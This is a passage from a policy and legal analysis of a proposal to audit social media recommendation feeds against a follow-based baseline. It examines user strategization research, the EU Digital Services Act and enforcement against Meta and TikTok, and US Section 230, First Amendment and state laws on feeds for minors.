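Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 people to use a custom music player and analyzed the results for 657. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information. The songs were random throughout, so only the participants' beliefs differed.

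Participants told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds and clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned, so they probably weren't just trying to please the experimenters.

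Afterward, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. This figure is rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the written answers, and its results varied a good deal between runs. In their answers, some participants said they had liked a Blink-182 song they didn't enjoy, hoping to hear more rock or punk.

The default baseline uses follows and subscriptions instead of likes, so it avoids some of this problem. But one participant reported subscribing to dozens of YouTube channels to make their interests harder for the algorithm to predict, and an auditor would treat each of those subscriptions as consent.

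The rule would also change the effect of following someone. Maya can follow a talkative cousin out of politeness today, knowing that the platform will soon learn to hide most of the cousin's posts. Under the rule, all of those posts would enter her baseline, and she might unfollow the cousin. Lists of follows from before the rule would then be a poor guide to what people want under it.

### A baseline in the user's own words

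Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest that platforms offer several algorithms and better ways to give feedback, so that users have less reason to send signals through their behavior. Some companies have begun to accept requests in plain language. In February 2026 Meta introduced a feature on its text app Threads that lets users say what they want to see more or less of in a public post beginning "Dear Algo". The feed then adjusts for three days.

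A description like this could also define a baseline. Suppose Maya writes that she wants mostly local news, some posts from friends and a little cycling. The regulator could translate this into probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. For each place in the feed, the baseline algorithm would choose a category with those probabilities and then pick a matching post at random. The draws would be independent, as the test requires, and the rest of the audit would stay the same. The auditor could invent descriptions for test users, so no one would have to hand over a real one. The platform would also find it harder to shift this baseline by recommending accounts, although a feed can still influence what people ask for.

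People may ask for a narrower range of content than they follow. Milli and colleagues built a feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 that the person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. Because each feed drew on so few tweets, the study can't show whether people would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents.

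Someone would also have to decide what the words mean. "Mostly" could be 55% or 90%, and a post about a new bike lane could count as local news or as cycling. If the platform used its own language model to decide, it would again be setting the standard for its own feed. The regulator would need to define the terms in advance or have the auditor interpret them with a separate model.

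## How the proposal fits EU and US law

Cen, Mądry and Shah argue from US law. They never mention the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, which the EU adopted six months before they posted their paper. Comparing their proposal with the DSA is still useful because EU regulators already have most of the access the audit needs. In the US, the proposal would need a new law, and several court rulings since 2023 bear on whether courts would uphold it.

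### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's term for filtering algorithms is "recommender systems." Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces these duties.

| DSA article | Duty or power | Nearest equivalent in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. If they offer several options, users can switch at any time, from the place where the feed appears. | None. The auditor doesn't need an explanation, and users don't choose between feeds. |
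| 38 | Very large platforms offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. | The baseline feed, which only the auditor has to see |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take reasonable measures against them. | A limit on the distance from the baseline, whether or not the difference does harm |
| 37 | Very large platforms pay for an independent audit every year. | The statistical test |
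| 40, 69 and 72 | Regulators can demand data, explanations and access to algorithms. Approved researchers can apply for data. | Black-box access to both algorithms |

The DSA gives users an alternative feed, while the proposal limits how far the main feed may depart from the baseline. Suppose Maya uses Facebook in Amsterdam. Under the DSA, Facebook must offer her a feed without profiling (automated predictions about her interests). If she never opens it, her main feed can stay as full of cycling as before. Under the proposal, she would not need to see the baseline, but her main feed would have to stay close to it.

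Article 38 helps people who change their settings, and the proposal is meant to also help those who don't, who are probably the majority. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited participants on X, about three quarters were using the algorithmic feed.

The Article 38 option also isn't necessarily a good baseline. A feed of the most popular videos in a country involves no profiling, but it may contain nothing the user agreed to see. TikTok's version is roughly like this, mixing locally popular videos with globally popular ones. A chronological feed of followed accounts also satisfies Article 38 and is much closer to what Cen and her coauthors have in mind.

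The DSA protects people who post more than the proposal does. Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give reasons when it demotes a post as illegal or against its terms. But if Facebook ranks the local newspaper's articles low in Maya's feed because she scrolls past council news, it doesn't have to give the newspaper a reason. The proposal's baseline rule would protect the newspaper a little, although Facebook could still replace its articles with similar ones from strangers.

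Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act come closest to regulating the main feed. Platforms must consider the design of their recommender systems when they assess risks (Verfassungsblog, 2023), which include harm to elections, public health and minors. A large gap between a feed and its baseline doesn't count as a risk in itself, so the Commission would have to connect it to one of these harms.

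### Could EU regulators run the test?

The European Commission could probably run most of the proposed audit under the Digital Services Act. Article 40 lets regulators request data and, as the law firm Freshfields notes, an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tests it. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, and Article 69 gives it similar powers during inspections. None of these articles expressly mentions running an algorithm on invented users, but access to the algorithm should make that possible. The Commission could also check the results against records of the feeds that real users received, which would make it harder for a platform to behave well only during the test.

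The Commission may have a source of test users. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, describes an August 2025 call for tenders in which the Commission sought detailed models of how people interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling. Models like these could generate more realistic inputs than an auditor would invent.

The DSA does not require platforms to maintain a baseline algorithm, and it sets no permitted distance from one. Under Article 40(2), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, regulators may use the data they request only to monitor and assess compliance with the DSA. The Commission could therefore use the test's results as evidence that a platform had misjudged a risk, but a separate baseline law would need its own access powers. That law would also have to come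 from the EU, because the DSA largely prevents member states from adding their own rules on the same matters.

Independent researchers have less access. Since 29 October 2025 they have been able to apply for platforms' non-public data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. This data could let them study real users' feeds over time, but it doesn't let them run the algorithm on inputs they choose.

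### The Dutch case against Meta

The best test so far of the right to a non-profiled feed came from a private lawsuit. In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched users from the chronological feed back to the profiled one after they visited another section or reopened the app.

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling and to make that option easy to find. According to Fabbri, the judges reasoned that moving around an app is not a decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly wears them down and infringes their autonomy. They relied on Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA and on its ban on manipulative design in Article 25.

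Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty, which accrues at €100,000 per day of noncompliance, to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

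The appeal ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks. The proceedings were for urgent, provisional relief. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, saying it would contest that finding in full proceedings, so the appeal judges ruled mainly on urgency and penalties. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

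By August 2026 Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). Establishing this took months of repeated testing with help from users and outside experts. Meta was introducing the changes in stages and showing different groups different versions of the same screen. When testers saw something unexpected, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a violation. They were only checking for a menu and a saved setting. An auditor of the feed would have the same trouble working out which version of the algorithm a user gets, and wouldn't be able to see the answer on a screen.

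Bits of Freedom also complained that Meta removed useful functions for people who chose the feed without profiling. The courts didn't rule on this because the group hadn't based a claim on it. The complaint illustrates a weakness of requiring an alternative feed, since a company can comply and still make that feed unpleasant to use. The baseline rule avoids this problem because nobody has to use the baseline.

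### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission has moved more slowly on users' choice of feed than on enforcing Articles 34 and 35. Fabbri found that, as of July 2026, it had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3). Under Articles 34 and 35, it preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalized recommender system, broke the DSA. It reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

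The finding closest to the proposal came on 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected that TikTok recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the harm came from repetition. They want TikTok to base recommendations more on what users explicitly ask for and less on signals such as how long they watch.

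TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control. It can still challenge the evidence before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

The investigation supports Cen and colleagues' assumption that regulators can audit a platform without its exact algorithm. Officials analyzed about 20,000 videos along with internal documents and data, and one of them told reporters that they hadn't needed it. But the officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Cen and her coauthors publish their formula and expect platforms to audit themselves beforehand, so only the inputs could stay secret.

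The two approaches would often agree about rabbit holes. Suppose one in 30 posts from the accounts a teenager follows is about sadness. With α at 0.01, the one-feature version of the test allows at most four such posts in a feed of 30, so a feed with a long run of them would fail. But if a teenager follows nobody, there is no default baseline to compare the feed with.

The approaches could conflict for someone who already follows many such accounts. The Commission criticizes TikTok for failing to diversify such a person's feed, while the baseline rule would limit how much TikTok could diversify it, as with the user who follows conspiracy theorists. An EU version of the rule would need an exception for measures that reduce a recognized risk. Cen and colleagues recommend other regulations alongside theirs but don't say which should prevail in a conflict.

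The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency duties, as Lexology Pro reported in *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026). Its latest finding against Meta, from 3 December 2026, concerns scam advertisements, not the ranking of posts.

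The yearly audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) don't have to measure how far a platform's main feed differs from a feed without profiling, because no duty in the DSA limits that difference. In the first audit reports, which came out in late 2024, auditors assessed each duty separately and gave it a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion. For Article 38, a platform can get a positive conclusion if the auditor establishes that a feed without profiling exists and works.

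Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls slow enforcement the DSA's great weakness. Regulators start from the platforms' own risk reports and then have to prove that something is wrong without clear enough standards for judging it. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies must show they meet, including default feeds built on preferences users have expressly stated. The baseline rule has the right form for such a standard because it sets a number that a platform either meets or misses. But that number depends on α and the length of the feed, and a regulator would still have to explain why a feed becomes unsafe at that point.

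In September 2026 the Commission took a narrower step, proposing a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A platform could comply by adding other signals, even if the resulting feed differed greatly from what the child follows.

### Does the rule avoid Section 230?

Cen, Mądry and Shah argue that their rule is compatible with Section 230 because it holds a platform responsible only for how its selection of posts compares with the user's own choices, not for the content of the posts.

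Cen and colleagues hardly need their argument about Section 230 at the federal level, because Congress could pass a baseline rule and exempt it from that statute in the same bill. The argument matters more for states, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. A platform could reply that choosing and arranging other people's posts is what a publisher does, and that the audit penalizes it for doing so. A platform that failed the audit for demoting conspiracy theories could also cite Section 230's protection for restricting objectionable material in good faith.

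*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) helps the states. A mother sued TikTok for recommending a video of a dangerous stunt to her ten-year-old daughter, who died after attempting it. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230, which covers information from others, didn't block the claim. The court suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching.

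Other appeals courts disagree with *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook against a claim about its recommendations. *Anderson* also has a drawback for anyone defending a baseline rule. If recommendations are the platform's own speech, Section 230 is less of an obstacle, but the First Amendment is a bigger one.

### Keller's argument and the First Amendment

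Keller argued that under laws based on user control, speakers lose reach only because others chose not to listen. She gave two more reasons why such laws avoid many First Amendment problems. First, the government doesn't favor any content. Second, when the Supreme Court has struck down restrictions on communications technology, it has often named individual choice as the less restrictive alternative. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), for example, the Court rejected limits on when cable companies could show sexual programs, because any household could ask its cable company to block the channel.

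Cen and her coauthors apply this reasoning to a rule that gives users less choice than in *Playboy*, where each household could decide for itself. Under the baseline rule, Maya can keep all the cycling videos she enjoys only by changing whom she follows. The strangers whose posts disappear from her feed lose her as an audience even though she never chose to stop listening.

The larger obstacle is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which the Supreme Court decided a year after the paper appeared. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, had challenged Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate content. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed from other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state can't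 override those choices just to create what it considers a better balance of views.

A platform could make a strong case from this. Suppose Facebook wants to remove most conspiracy theories from the feed of a user whose baseline is full of them. The rule would force it to keep showing posts it would rather leave out, which is close to what Texas wanted. Cen, Mądry and Shah also defend user-driven rules partly as a way to correct the imbalance of power between platforms and users, and a court could see that as another attempt to change the mix of speech. The auditor also has to decide which features of a post to measure. If a regulator picks political leaning, the rule starts to look like regulation of political content.

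Supporters of the rule have good answers to some of these objections. The rule favors no viewpoint, doesn't require any particular post and leaves a platform free to add labels or publish its own views. Courts review content-neutral rules less strictly than content-based ones, and in *Turner v. FCC* (1997) the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), it held that a rule isn't automatically content-based just because an official has to read a sign to apply it. The government could also justify the rule as a way to give users what they signed up for, which is easier to defend than balancing public debate.

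The majority in *Moody* said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying the platform's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added in a concurrence that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. If courts decide that such ranking isn't expression, a baseline rule for it would be much safer from a First Amendment challenge.

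But few large platforms run a feed like that. They demote posts that break or nearly break their rules, and staff decide what the algorithm should value, as they did for Facebook's 2018 formula. The rule covers the whole feed, so it would restrict these judgments along with the predictions. An auditor could try to separate the two by applying the platform's moderation rules to the baseline too. The test would then measure mainly the effect of personalization, but the platform would have more control over the standard it is tested against.

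### State laws on feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) is the closest thing in US law to a baseline rule. A platform may not give a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is roughly one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user, with an exception for posts from accounts the minor has asked to see. In effect, the law makes something like the baseline feed the default for children.

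NetChoice sued, and on 9 September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld a district court's refusal to block the feed restrictions. According to *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the district court had found that the definition of an addictive feed was not based on content. It had also found that NetChoice hadn't shown how the law would apply across the internet as a whole, which *Moody* requires of anyone who challenges an entire law at once. The case went back to the district court with a small part of the law still blocked, according to Project DISCO's *Case Note*.

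This is encouraging for the proposal, but the Ninth Circuit didn't decide that the feed restrictions are constitutional. An individual platform can still challenge them with evidence about its own feed. NetChoice argues that the law gives the government more power over how people share legal speech, and that it will force platforms to collect sensitive data from adults and minors. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit again faulted NetChoice for challenging a whole law, this time California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, without enough evidence. The court ruled against NetChoice both times largely because of how it brought its cases, and hasn't settled whether a personalized feed is protected speech.

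New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in 2024. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and the attorney general published a draft in September 2025.

Both laws are easier to defend than the baseline rule. They protect children, where courts accept more regulation, and they let a parent opt out. They also depend on what data the algorithm uses and where a post comes from, so officials don't have to compare what posts say. A baseline rule could copy these features by letting adults switch it off and by measuring only the share of posts from each followed account. But then Facebook couldn't make up for Maya's missing newspaper articles by suggesting posts about local news, and Cen and colleagues rely on such flexibility to limit the rule's burden on platforms.
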